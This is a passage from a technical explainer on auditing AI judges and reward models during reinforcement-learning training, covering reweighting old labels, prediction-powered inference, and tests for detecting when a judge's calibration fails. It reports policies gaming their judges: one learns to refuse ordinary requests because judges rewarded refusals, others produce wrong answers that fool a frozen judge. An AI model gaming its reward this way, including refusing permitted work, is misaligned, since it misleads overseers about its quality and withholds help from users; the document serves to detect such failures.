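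Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the matching can go wrong. If the old task is to pick the vegetable out of a set of fruits, and the new one is to pick the fruit out of a set of vegetables, the model can match fruits with vegetables and learn the wrong rule. Similarly, the model could match a new reward-hacking exploit with old responses that people liked. Matching the old responses to the new ones as a whole also tends to assume that both sets contain the same share of good responses, although training is meant to change that share.

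In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) instead create artificial preferences. After a first round of training, they sample ten responses to each instruction and group the ones that mean the same thing. If the largest group is big enough, they treat its highest-scoring response as better than a random response from another group. They add these pairs to the human preferences, refit the reward model, and train the policy again from the start. A second version trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what two responses to the same instruction have in common, without creating any preferences.

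This is one of the few experiments in which people judged the final outputs. They preferred the policy trained with artificial preferences to a reference model on 57.4% of AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions, compared with 56.5% for the second version and 55.1% for ordinary PPO. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the gain over PPO may be due to chance. Ackermann and colleagues' own implementation of the artificial-preference version did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons, according to their gold judge.

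Using agreement among responses as a sign of quality is especially risky once a policy has found an exploit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a policy learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests, so its refusals could easily have formed the largest group. Lang and colleagues' method would then have taught the reward model to prefer refusals.

### When reweighting has to produce a number

A reward model can be useful for training even if its scores are somewhat off, but a re-audit has to produce an accurate figure. Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark tests reweighting on a task of this kind, estimating the average quality of a policy's outputs. It uses 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and five policies:

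- Llama 3.3 70B, whose responses serve as the old data
- a clone, which is the same model and prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- an adversarial policy that gives deliberately unhelpful and confusing answers

GPT-5 again served as the gold judge in place of people, and the cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much. Landesberg and Narayan compared 13 ways of estimating each policy's average GPT-5 score. They varied the number of prompts and labels and used 50 random seeds for each combination.

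With ordinary importance weights, the estimates ordered only 38% of policy pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The effective sample size was below 1% for every policy except the clone, so Landesberg and Narayan stabilized the weights by replacing them with a smoother function of the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%, but the estimates still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly.

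The method that worked generated new responses from each policy instead of reweighting old ones. The cheap judge scored the new responses, and labels on the old policy's responses were used to convert those scores into expected GPT-5 scores. This method ordered 94% of pairs correctly when the conversion also accounted for response length. Adding the reweighted old data did not improve it. Training produces new responses anyway, so this method needs no more human labels than reweighting does.

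A high effective sample size can be a bad sign. At 95%, the weights typically differ from 1 by only about 23%. A weighted average with such even weights has to stay close to the old policy's average, whichever policy it is supposed to describe. This would explain why, leaving out the adversarial policy, the stabilized estimates had an average error of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly as low as the best method's 0.022. The remaining policies were of similar quality, so giving almost the same estimate for each one produced small errors but useless rankings.

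### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate of this type. They choose a region T of responses that are typical of the new policy. The limit is

standard error ≥ σ × α/√(β × n) × √(1 + χ²)

Here n is the number of old responses, α is the share of the new policy's responses that fall in T, and β is the share of the old policy's responses that do. The lowest label noise for any response in T is σ, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within T. If the old policy rarely produced anything in T, β is small and the limit is high. Smoothing the weights can't lower the limit, because it doesn't add any responses in T.

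They define T using the average log-probability per token that the new policy gives a response. A response is typical if its average meets a cutoff that 90% of the new policy's own responses meet, so α is 0.9. Their measure of target-typicality coverage is β, the share of old responses that meet the same cutoff. They recommend against relying on reweighted data if β is below 0.70.

| New policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | After stabilizing | Target-typicality coverage |
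|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Only the clone passes the threshold, a working rule that Landesberg and Narayan set for detecting quality differences of about 0.02 with around 5,000 prompts. The threshold is also less directly tied to the bound than it looks. Coverage of 19% makes α/√β about 2, but they report that standard errors for the larger model were inflated about 24 times. Most of that inflation seems to come from the χ² term, so low coverage is better understood as a warning sign than as the full cause.

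Faulty probabilities also contributed to the problem. The clone is the same model as the old policy, so all of its weights should have been 1 and its raw effective sample size 100%, not 26%. Landesberg and Narayan obtained the log-probabilities through a commercial service, and they can't separate the resulting errors from the effect of poor coverage. A developer who runs both models directly should have less trouble with such errors.

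Accurate probabilities would not have solved the problem, though. In a simulation with exact weights, coverage fell from above 80% for 25-token responses to below 1% for 400-token ones, unless the policies differed only slightly. The error of the reweighted estimates grew by a factor of 20 to 50 over the same range, while estimates from new responses stayed accurate.

Scoring new responses with the old judge can also mislead, as it did for the adversarial policy. That policy's average residual was −0.31, so the converted judge scores overstated its quality by 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale. The same judge score now went with much worse responses, as in the example of unsupported claims, even though GPT-5's standard had not changed. Landesberg and Narayan found this with a mean-residual test, which requires fresh labels on the new policy's outputs. The other three policies passed the test.

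### Where old labels still help

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ackermann and colleagues needed a reward model that pointed training in a better direction, so they could accept the bias from nearly uniform weights. Landesberg and Narayan needed correct averages, but similar flattening hid the differences they were trying to measure. The policies they compared also differed more than nearby training checkpoints would, since they included another model and a deliberately bad one. Neither experiment tested the most promising use, applying full weights when the policy has moved only a fraction of a nat since its last human labels.

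By the formula above, reweighting should work up to a distance of about half a nat, where the labels keep roughly a third of their value. This distance is measured from the policy whose outputs people last labelled, so every re-audit resets it to zero. To calculate the weights, the developer has to keep that policy's checkpoint, or at least its log-probabilities for the labelled responses.

Further out, old labels are more useful in combination with fresh ones. Suppose a developer has 4,500 old labels and buys 500 new ones on current outputs. The old policy then accounts for 90% of the pooled labels, and the correct weight for each response is

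w = current probability ÷ (0.9 × old probability + 0.1 × current probability)

This weight cannot exceed 10, so the pool is always worth at least 500 labels, as many as the fresh ones alone. If the log-weights between the two policies are normal, the pool is worth roughly 1,100 labels at 2 nats and 640 at 5. The 4,500 old labels alone would be worth about 82 at 2 nats and less than one at 5. Ackermann and colleagues used the same formula to limit their weights, but without any fresh labels, which introduces bias. The formula is exact when fresh labels make up a tenth of the pool.

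## How do a few fresh human labels correct many judge scores?

A few hundred fresh human labels can correct the average of thousands of judge scores, because they show how far the judge is off on average. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It works even when the judge is badly biased, as long as people label outputs from the current policy. The savings in human labels are modest. With a judge of ordinary quality, 400 labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate about as precise as 550 labels alone.

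### Subtracting the judge's average error

Suppose a developer wants to know the policy's win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer its response to a fixed reference model's. The judge compares the two responses on 10,000 prompts and scores the policy's response as the winner on 62% of them. People make the same comparison on 400 other prompts, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge scores those too.

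| | People say win | People say loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says win | 188 | 60 |
| Judge says loss | 32 | 120 |

The judge wrongly called a win 60 times and wrongly called a loss 32 times. These errors partly cancel, so it overstated the win rate by (60 − 32)/400, or 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 55%. In general,

estimate = judge's average on all N outputs − average of (judge − human) on the n labelled outputs

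*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and extended it to medians, regressions and other quantities. For a simple average, the method is the difference estimator, an old tool from survey statistics.

To see why the estimate is unbiased, let p be the judge's true average on current outputs and θ the human average. Over many repetitions, the first term averages p, and the second averages p − θ because the labelled outputs are a random sample of current outputs. Subtracting the second from the first leaves θ. This holds even for a judge that scores at random, although the estimate would be noisy. The argument assumes that nobody trained the judge on these 400 labels. The sample can favor some outputs over others, as long as the developer knows each output's probability of being selected and weights the labels accordingly.

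The standard error combines the noise in the two terms:

standard error = √(variance of (judge − human)/n + variance of judge/N)

In the example, the standard error is √(0.2251/400 + 0.2356/10,000), or about 0.024. With the 400 human labels alone, it would be √(0.55 × 0.45/400), or about 0.025. The 10,000 judge scores therefore barely reduce the error, and another 100,000 would not help much either, because 96% of the remaining variance comes from the labelled comparisons.

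### What goes wrong with labels from an earlier policy

If the 400 labels are for an earlier policy's outputs, the second term measures the judge's average error on those outputs and no longer cancels the p in the first term. The estimate is then off by the difference between the judge's average error on the current policy's outputs and its average error on the earlier policy's.

Suppose training continues after the audit and the policy picks up a style that the judge overrates. The judge still scores 85% of the real wins as wins, but it now does the same for half of the real losses, up from a third. The true win rate falls from 55% to 50%, while the judge's scores give a win rate of about 68%. Subtracting the old 7-point correction gives 61%, so the corrected win rate has risen by 6 points even though the true one has fallen by 5. Fresh human labels would put the judge's error at about 18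 points and lower the estimate to 50%.

The standard error does not reflect this, because it measures only sampling noise. Importance weights could in principle make the old labels usable again, but reweighting works only over short distances.

### Giving the judge less weight

Plain prediction-powered inference trusts the judge too much in this example. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ, which is easiest to understand if the formula starts from the human labels:

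estimate = human average on the n labelled outputs + λ × (judge's average on all N − judge's average on the n)

With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The formula uses the judge to check whether the labelled sample was lucky. In the example, the judge gave the 400 prompts the same 62% win rate as the 10,000, so the estimate is 55% whatever the value of λ. If the judge had scored 65% of the 400 as wins, those prompts would probably have been slightly more favourable to the policy than average, and the estimate would fall by λ × 3 points.

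The best weight is

λ = covariance of judge and human ÷ ((1 + n/N) × variance of judge)

which here is 0.129/(1.04 × 0.2356), or 0.53. There is an intuitive reading of this number. When the judge says win, people agree 76% of the time (188 of 248), and when it says loss, people still say win 21% of the time (32 of 152). Switching the judge's verdict from loss to win therefore raises the chance of a human win by 55 points, not 100, so each extra point in the judge's win rate is worth only about half a point. If that difference were below 50 points, plain prediction-powered inference would do worse than throwing the judge's scores away.

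With the best λ, the standard error falls to 0.021. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 550 comparisons, so each of the 400 labels is equivalent to about 1.4 labels used alone. A developer can estimate λ from the same 400 labels, but with only a few dozen, that estimate becomes noisy too.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no judgments and large samples, no standard estimator can beat PPI++ on the same data. When a judge gives ratings, a single λ gives every step on the scale the same weight. In the paper's simulations, estimating the average human label separately for each rating produced narrower intervals.

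They also tested the methods on real human votes from Chatbot Arena. Claude Opus 4 faced three other models in 414 to 494 comparisons each, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as known and used them to correct the judge on the rest, then repeated this 1,000 times. In three of the six opponent-judge pairs, 90% intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 points for the plain method.

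These intervals are trustworthy, but the judges were too weak to make them visibly narrower. By the ordinary formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals of roughly 23 to 26 points.

### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's. Even with unlimited judge scores, each human label is worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

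labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.285 and the limit is 1.40. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can exceed this limit when both judgments are yes-or-no and people label a random sample. The table applies the formula to a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses.

| Judge's accuracy | Worth of one label at a 50% win rate | Worth of one label at a 90% win rate |
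|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.19 | 1.07 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| 85% | 1.96 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 1.64 |
| 95% | 5.26 | 2.53 |

As a policy improves against a fixed reference model during training, it moves towards the right-hand column, where the judge is less useful. Replacing the reference with a stronger model, so that the win rate stays near 50%, keeps the judge more useful, but the win rates are then no longer comparable with those of earlier checkpoints.

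Dorner and his coauthors' best-known result covers judges that are no better than the model they assess. If the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score, ρ² is at most one half, so a human label combined with the judge's scores is worth at most two human labels used alone.

The judge's agreement rate is the share of outputs that are either good and accepted or bad and rejected. The model's score is the share that are good, whether the judge accepts or rejects them. If the agreement rate is no higher than the score, the judge must reject at least as many good outputs as bad ones, so at least half of its rejections are wrong. This limits how much anyone can learn from the rejections, even if every output the judge accepts is good.

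A judge that often agrees with people may still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If 95% of outputs are good and a judge accepts a random 95% of all outputs, it agrees with people 90.5% of the time, but its scores don't help identify which outputs are good.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for real judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key in place of human labels, it stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, it stayed below two for GPT-4 and every model assessed. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Those judges are old, but the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, not on how strong either is in absolute terms. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model has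 a limit of four, and one that makes a tenth as many has a limit of twenty. A judge can therefore save many human labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews a study needs to reach a target effective sample size. To match 1,000 human labels, a study using the example judge would need about 735 human labels alongside the judge's 10,000 scores. A judge can be useful without high agreement, as the paper stresses, but people still have to do most of the labelling if the judge is mediocre.

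### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing, where it converts the share of positive tests into the share of people who have a disease. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of real wins that it calls wins, and its specificity, the share of real losses that it calls losses. The judge's win rate p mixes real wins that it recognizes with real losses that it misses:

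p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for the true win rate gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 188/220, or 85%, and specificity is 120/180, or 67%. The formula gives (0.62 + 0.667 − 1)/0.521, which is 55% again. But the standard error of this estimate is 0.040, much larger than the 0.025 from the 400 human labels alone. About 150 human labels alone would give the same precision.

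The estimator is imprecise because it divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Here J is 0.521, so dividing by it nearly doubles every error in the numerator. Chen and colleagues prove that for any imperfect judge better than chance, this estimator is less precise in large samples than even plain prediction-powered inference. On their Chatbot Arena data, its 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point scale.

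*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which brought the method to AI judges, estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set and then applies them to a separate test set. If the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good, the two sets can contain different shares of good answers, so a developer can use old labels for calibration even after that share has changed.

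Suppose the old labels came from a policy with a 40% win rate, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed since. The judge would have overstated that policy's win rate by 14 points. Subtracting those 14 points from today's 62% gives 48%, but the sensitivity formula still gives the correct 55%.

Training against a judge tends to change its error rates. In the earlier scenario, where specificity fell from 67% to 50%, the formula with the old rates gives 66%, when the true value is 50%. That is only slightly better than the judge's raw 68%, and worse than the 61% from subtracting the old average error.

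Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works out the size of this mistake. If sensitivity and specificity have changed since the labelling, then

bias = (θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity)/J

where J is the old value. A small change in the judge's behavior can thus produce a large error when J is small. PPI++ offers no escape if the developer insists on reusing another model's labels. The only λ that would then make it unbiased is 1/J, and with that value it becomes the sensitivity formula.

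Fiedler tested the danger on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark, again using an answer key instead of human labelers. The judges read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used labels on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to correct the judges' scores for Gemma 3 12B.

On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 77%. The uncorrected scores from one judge, Mistral Large, gave an estimate of 70%, and correcting them with the sensitivity formula and Qwen's labels changed the estimate to 24%. The judge had marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. PPI++ with about 120 labels on Gemma's own answers gave 81%, with a 95% interval from 72% to 89%. Reusing Qwen's labels does not explain the whole error, because even for Qwen, with its own labels, the sensitivity formula gave 58% when the true accuracy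 was 72%. The formula was unstable because J was too low.

The mathematics questions are a better warning because nothing looked wrong in advance. J was higher, and its difference between the two models could have been due to chance. The models were almost equally accurate, yet with reused labels Gemma appeared 9 points worse than Qwen, and the 95% interval excluded zero. Two checkpoints of one policy should differ less than models from two companies, but the differences that training produces are the ones that raise the judge's score, so they are more likely to matter.

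The sensitivity formula is the better choice when the judge is strong, its error rates are stable, and nobody can label the current outputs. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, an AI judge decided which of 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%, so J was 0.84. No policy was being trained against the judge, but the paper still lists constant error rates across all the pairs as an assumption. During training, developers should use PPI++ if they can get fresh labels. Otherwise, they should treat the sensitivity formula's result as a guess that depends on the judge not having been exploited.

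With very few labels, some bias may be worth accepting for lower variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Making separate estimates for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident cut it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest, so the method is more attractive for a small first audit than once a developer has several hundred labels.

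### Dividing a budget between people and the judge

Judge scores are cheap but not always free, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many human labels and how many judge scores to buy. If the developer buys n human labels at c_h each and N judge scores at c_j each, the budget is c_h × n + c_j × N. The variance of the estimate is σ_r²/n + σ_f²/N, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the residuals (the human labels minus the judge's calibrated predictions) and σ_f is the standard deviation of the predictions.

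At the best split, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whether it goes to people or to the judge. An extra dollar buys 1/c_h human labels, each of which reduces the variance by about σ_r²/n², and the same reasoning applies to judge scores. So

σ_r²/(c_h × n²) = σ_f²/(c_j × N²)

which rearranges to

n/N = (σ_r/σ_f) × √(c_j/c_h)

Landesberg and Narayan call their version of this result the Square Root Law. Because of the square root, if the two spreads are equal and a judge score costs 1/100 as much as a human label, the judge should supply only about 10 times as many scores as people supply labels.

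In the example, the calibrated prediction is 0.76 when the judge says win and 0.21 when it says loss. That makes σ_f about 0.27 and σ_r about 0.42, a ratio of 1.58. If a human label costs $1 and a judge score costs one cent, n/N is 0.158, or about six judge scores for every human label. A budget of $500 can buy:

| Human labels | Judge scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 0.021 |
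| 470 | 3,000 | 0.020 |

The differences are necessarily small because this judge's scores correlate only weakly with human labels. If a judge score costs more than about 8% as much as a human label, the developer would do better to spend the whole budget on human labels.

Under this rule, the best split between labels and judge scores is the one where each source's share of the variance equals its share of the spending. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, GPT-5 stood in for the human labellers at 16 times the judge's price. With 5% of the prompts labelled and five policies to score, the labels accounted for about 90% of the variance but only about 14% of the spending, so the benchmark needed more labels and fewer judge scores.

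During training, the judge has usually scored the outputs already, so using those scores costs nothing extra. Under the rule, the whole budget should then go to human labels. The free scores have to come from the current policy, though, and from prompts the developer cares about. At Liu and colleagues' batch size, 10,000 scores would span about ten training steps. Buying scores makes more sense when the audit uses separate test prompts, or a slower and more expensive judge than the one in training.

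### An honest measure of progress, not a better reward

The correction applies to the average and leaves individual scores unchanged. In the example, about 2,300 of the judge's 10,000 verdicts are wrong, with about 1,500 false wins and 800 false losses. Knowing that these errors together overstate the average by 7 points doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

Subtracting 0.07 from every reward would not help either. GRPO measures each score in standard deviations from its group's average, and taking the same amount off every score leaves those distances unchanged. Replacing win and loss with the calibrated values 0.76 and 0.21 also leaves them unchanged, so the policy would still learn from the same mistakes.

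Correcting individual rewards requires predicting which outputs the judge gets wrong. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tries something closer to this by combining many judges into a calibrated probability for each comparison. Li calibrated on half of RewardBench 2's 1,865 labelled comparisons and tested on the other half. The average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with only the five most accurate, because even weak judges' disagreements helped identify uncertain cases. The calibration used over 900 labelled pairs from the same benchmark as the test pairs, and no policy was being trained against the judges.

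The corrected average gives a training run a measure of progress that the policy can't inflate by fooling the judge. In the scenario above, the win rate measured by the judge rose from 62% to 68% between two audits, so a developer watching only that rate would have kept training, but the corrected rate fell from 55% to 50%.

With 400 labels at each audit, however, the difference between the two corrected rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 5-point fall could be chance. Using the same prompts at both audits would usually reduce that noise. The same labels give stronger evidence that the judge's average error grew, from 7 points to about 18, an increase of three standard errors. But a developer who runs this test at every checkpoint must account for the repeated testing.

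## How can a trainer tell that the judge's calibration has failed?

A trainer can check directly by having people label a random sample of the policy's current outputs and testing whether the judge's average error on them is still zero. For yes-or-no comparisons like those in the earlier examples, this takes about 180 labels to catch a 10-point error and about 700 to catch a 5-point one. Signals that are easier to collect can show that the outputs have changed, or that somebody has changed the judge, but they can't show that the judge is now wrong about the policy's outputs.

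### Signals that need no human labels

Several quantities that developers already log will change when a policy starts to exploit its judge, but most of them also change when training is going well.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The only reward came from a frozen AI judge that did not see the correct answers, and an answer key took the place of human labels. Wang recorded the KL divergence at which the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. This happened at 5.0 to 7.3 nats with one pairing of policy and judge, and at 13.5 to 15.8 nats with another, in the two runs that logged the figure. An alarm set at 10 nats would have come too late for the first pairing and too early for the second.

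The judge's own scores are no better as a warning sign, because they can rise while the policy's answers get worse. When the smaller policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of its test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

Comparing the whole distribution of scores adds little. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on features of text to detect a modified model, and the same test works on judge scores. For each possible score, it compares the share of each sample that falls below that score, and it reports the largest difference. With 10,000 scores from before training and 10,000 from now, a difference of 2 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. But training is meant to raise scores, so the test will nearly always find a difference, whether or not the judge's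 calibration has failed. An unchanged distribution doesn't show that the calibration has held either, because responses with the same score can get worse, as in the earlier example.

Response length is worth watching because many reward models favor longer answers even when they are no more helpful, a bias that *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes. But a steady length is weak evidence that the judge is still calibrated. In nearly all of Wang's pairings, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't, for example 124 tokens against 146. They were fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic error, and had no odd surface feature that a developer could have tracked.

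Disagreement among judges comes closest to revealing an actual error. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 40% of outputs, one of them must be wrong each time. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 40%, so the worse judge is wrong on at least 20% of outputs. The disagreement rate doesn't show which judge is worse. Low disagreement may only mean that both judges make the same mistake, as when both of Liu and colleagues' judges rewarded refusals. Wang had a Llama model re-score wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly ever fooled the Llama model, but some that had fooled the two larger judges did.

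The policy's internal activations are another possible sign of failure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that they differ between overoptimized and normal responses. But the researchers already knew which responses were overoptimized, and a developer would need labels to identify them.

### Testing whether the outputs have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. One common test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between the sets with a similarity function, or kernel, that the developer chooses. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, define it as

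MMD = average similarity within the old outputs + average similarity within the new outputs − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal in expectation and the MMD is zero.

In the earlier hypothetical case, training raised the share of answers with unsupported claims from 5% to 50%. Suppose the similarity of two answers is 1 if both contain such claims or neither does, and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is then 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 within the old outputs, 0.5 within the new ones, and 0.5 between the two sets. The MMD is 0.905 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.405. To check whether chance could explain this value, the developer pools the outputs, splits them at random into two sets many times, and counts how often the MMD is at least this large.

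The kernel determines which changes the test can detect, and the one in this example detects only changes in unsupported claims. With a characteristic kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical (*AgentProv*, 2026), so enough samples will expose any difference. With small samples, Gao, Liang and Guestrin had more success with a simpler kernel that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token.

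In the classifier test, which needs no kernel, the developer trains a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones and measures its accuracy on held-out outputs, half old and half new. If nothing has changed, accuracy will be about 50%, and on 1,000 held-out outputs anything above about 53% is significant. In the example, a classifier that looks only for unsupported claims would recognize 95% of the old outputs and 50% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 72.5%. The outputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new are good ones for a person to read first.

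Both tests are too sensitive to use as alarms during training. Gao, Liang and Guestrin fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at a low learning rate. After a single pass of 42 steps, their MMD test detected the change more than half the time, even when they trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. An ordinary training run would trigger such a test early and repeatedly.

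Like KL divergence, MMD and the classifier test react to harmless changes as strongly as to harmful ones. If the new outputs contained bulleted lists instead of unsupported claims, the MMD would still be 0.405 and the classifier's accuracy 72.5%. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, the larger model and the one with a different system prompt produced outputs very unlike the original policy's, yet the judge's old calibration still held for both. That benchmark used GPT-5's judgments in place of people's.

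### The mean-residual test

The labelled test is simpler than any of these. Let f be the judge's calibrated prediction for an output and Y the human label, so that the residual is Y − f. Averaging over the current policy's outputs gives

average of Y − average of f = average of (Y − f)

The left side is the error in the judge's average, and the right side is the mean residual. The judge's average is therefore unbiased exactly when the mean residual is zero. This holds no matter how much the outputs have changed, as long as people label a random sample of current outputs and the developer has not used those labels to fit f.

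To run the test, the developer divides the mean residual by its standard error, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals and n the number of labels. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of detecting a true error of size δ, the test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

labels. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

In the win-rate example, where the judge overstated the rate by 7 points, the simplest calibration subtracts 0.07 from every verdict. The residuals then have a standard deviation of about 0.47, which gives these sample sizes:

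| Error in the judge's average | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | about 4,300 |
| 5 points | about 700 |
| 10 points | about 180 |
| 20 points | about 45 |

Replacing the verdicts with the calibrated values 0.76 and 0.21 lowers the standard deviation to 0.42 and saves about a fifth of the labels.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each policy. With a standard deviation of 0.47, 50 labels would reliably detect only errors of at least 19 points, and 200 labels only errors of at least 9 points. Those sample sizes are enough to catch a gross failure like their adversarial policy, but not subtler ones. In a separate experiment on programming problems, with unit tests in place of people, they had GPT-4o-mini judge its own code and found a mean residual of −0.065, or 6.5 points. With the same standard deviation of 0.47, detecting an error of that size would take about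 410 labels.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the judge is still calibrated, especially if the sample was small. A developer who wants evidence that the judge's error is below 5 points should check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the error lies between −5 and 5. If the true error is zero, about 760 labels give an 80% chance of passing this check.

A significant result doesn't prove that training caused the error. In the example, the 7-point correction came from 400 labels and had a standard error of 2.4 points, so it could have been a few points off from the start. Whatever the cause, the developer should stop relying on the old correction.

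### When opposite errors cancel

A judge can have a mean residual of zero and still make large errors in both directions. Suppose it overrates long answers by 10 points and underrates short ones by 10 points, and the policy produces equal numbers of each. The mean residual is zero, so the judge should pass the test. But each update rewards length, and once 80% of answers are long, the mean residual is 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.06. The judge's errors on each type of answer haven't changed, so the training signal already favored long answers by the same amount when the judge passed.

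To catch this, Landesberg and Narayan suggest splitting the outputs into ten bins and testing the residuals in each. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each test must use a 0.5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point error then takes about 290 labels per bin, or 2,900 in all. With only two groups, it takes about 210 labels per group, or 420 in all.

For most audits, it is better to test two or three groups of outputs that the developer chooses in advance. One should be the outputs with the highest judge scores, because training makes such outputs more common. Another could be outputs with a feature that has become much more frequent, which the label-free signals can help identify. Choosing the groups after seeing the labels would invalidate the test, since some group will look bad by chance.

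### Checking more than once

Even if the judge stays perfectly calibrated, twenty independent checks at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. Checks that reuse earlier labels are not independent, so this chance still grows as checks are added, but more slowly.

If the developer knows in advance that there will be 20 checks, the simplest remedy is to run each at the 0.25% significance level. Each check then needs about 1.9 times as many labels, or roughly 330 to detect a 10-point error. But training runs seldom go as planned, and a developer who sees a worrying result will want to run another check.

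An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate however often the developer looks. It works like a series of bets. The developer starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each human label arrives, bets that the judge's prediction will turn out too high. After each label, the money changes by a factor of

1 − λ × residual

where λ is the size of the bet. If people rate the output lower than predicted, the residual is negative and the money grows. Here are four updates with λ = 0.5, using the calibrated predictions of 0.76 when the judge says win and 0.21 when it says loss:

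| Judge | Person | Residual | Factor | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win | loss | −0.76 | 1.38 | $1.38 |
| win | win | +0.24 | 0.88 | $1.21 |
| loss | loss | −0.21 | 1.105 | $1.34 |
| win | loss | −0.76 | 1.38 | $1.85 |

If the judge is calibrated, the residuals average zero and the factors average 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore raise an alarm at the 5% level if the money reaches $20, no matter when that happens. To look for errors in both directions, the developer runs a second series of bets that the predictions are too low, and raises both thresholds to $40.

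In the earlier scenario where the judge begins to count half of all real losses as wins, the calibrated predictions average 58% while the true win rate is 50%. With λ = 0.5, the money grows by about 1.4% per label and reaches $40 after roughly 270 labels. A single conventional test would need about 260 labels for 80% power, so being able to check the results at any time requires few extra labels here.

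A fixed bet loses money while the judge is accurate, about 2% per label in this case. After 100 labels with the judge still calibrated, the developer would have about 10 cents left, and a failure that began then would take about 160 more labels to detect. Adjusting λ to the average of past residuals reduces the loss, because the bets shrink when that average is close to zero. The test stays valid as long as each bet depends only on earlier labels and is small enough that the money can't go below zero.

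### Detecting a changed judge with anchors

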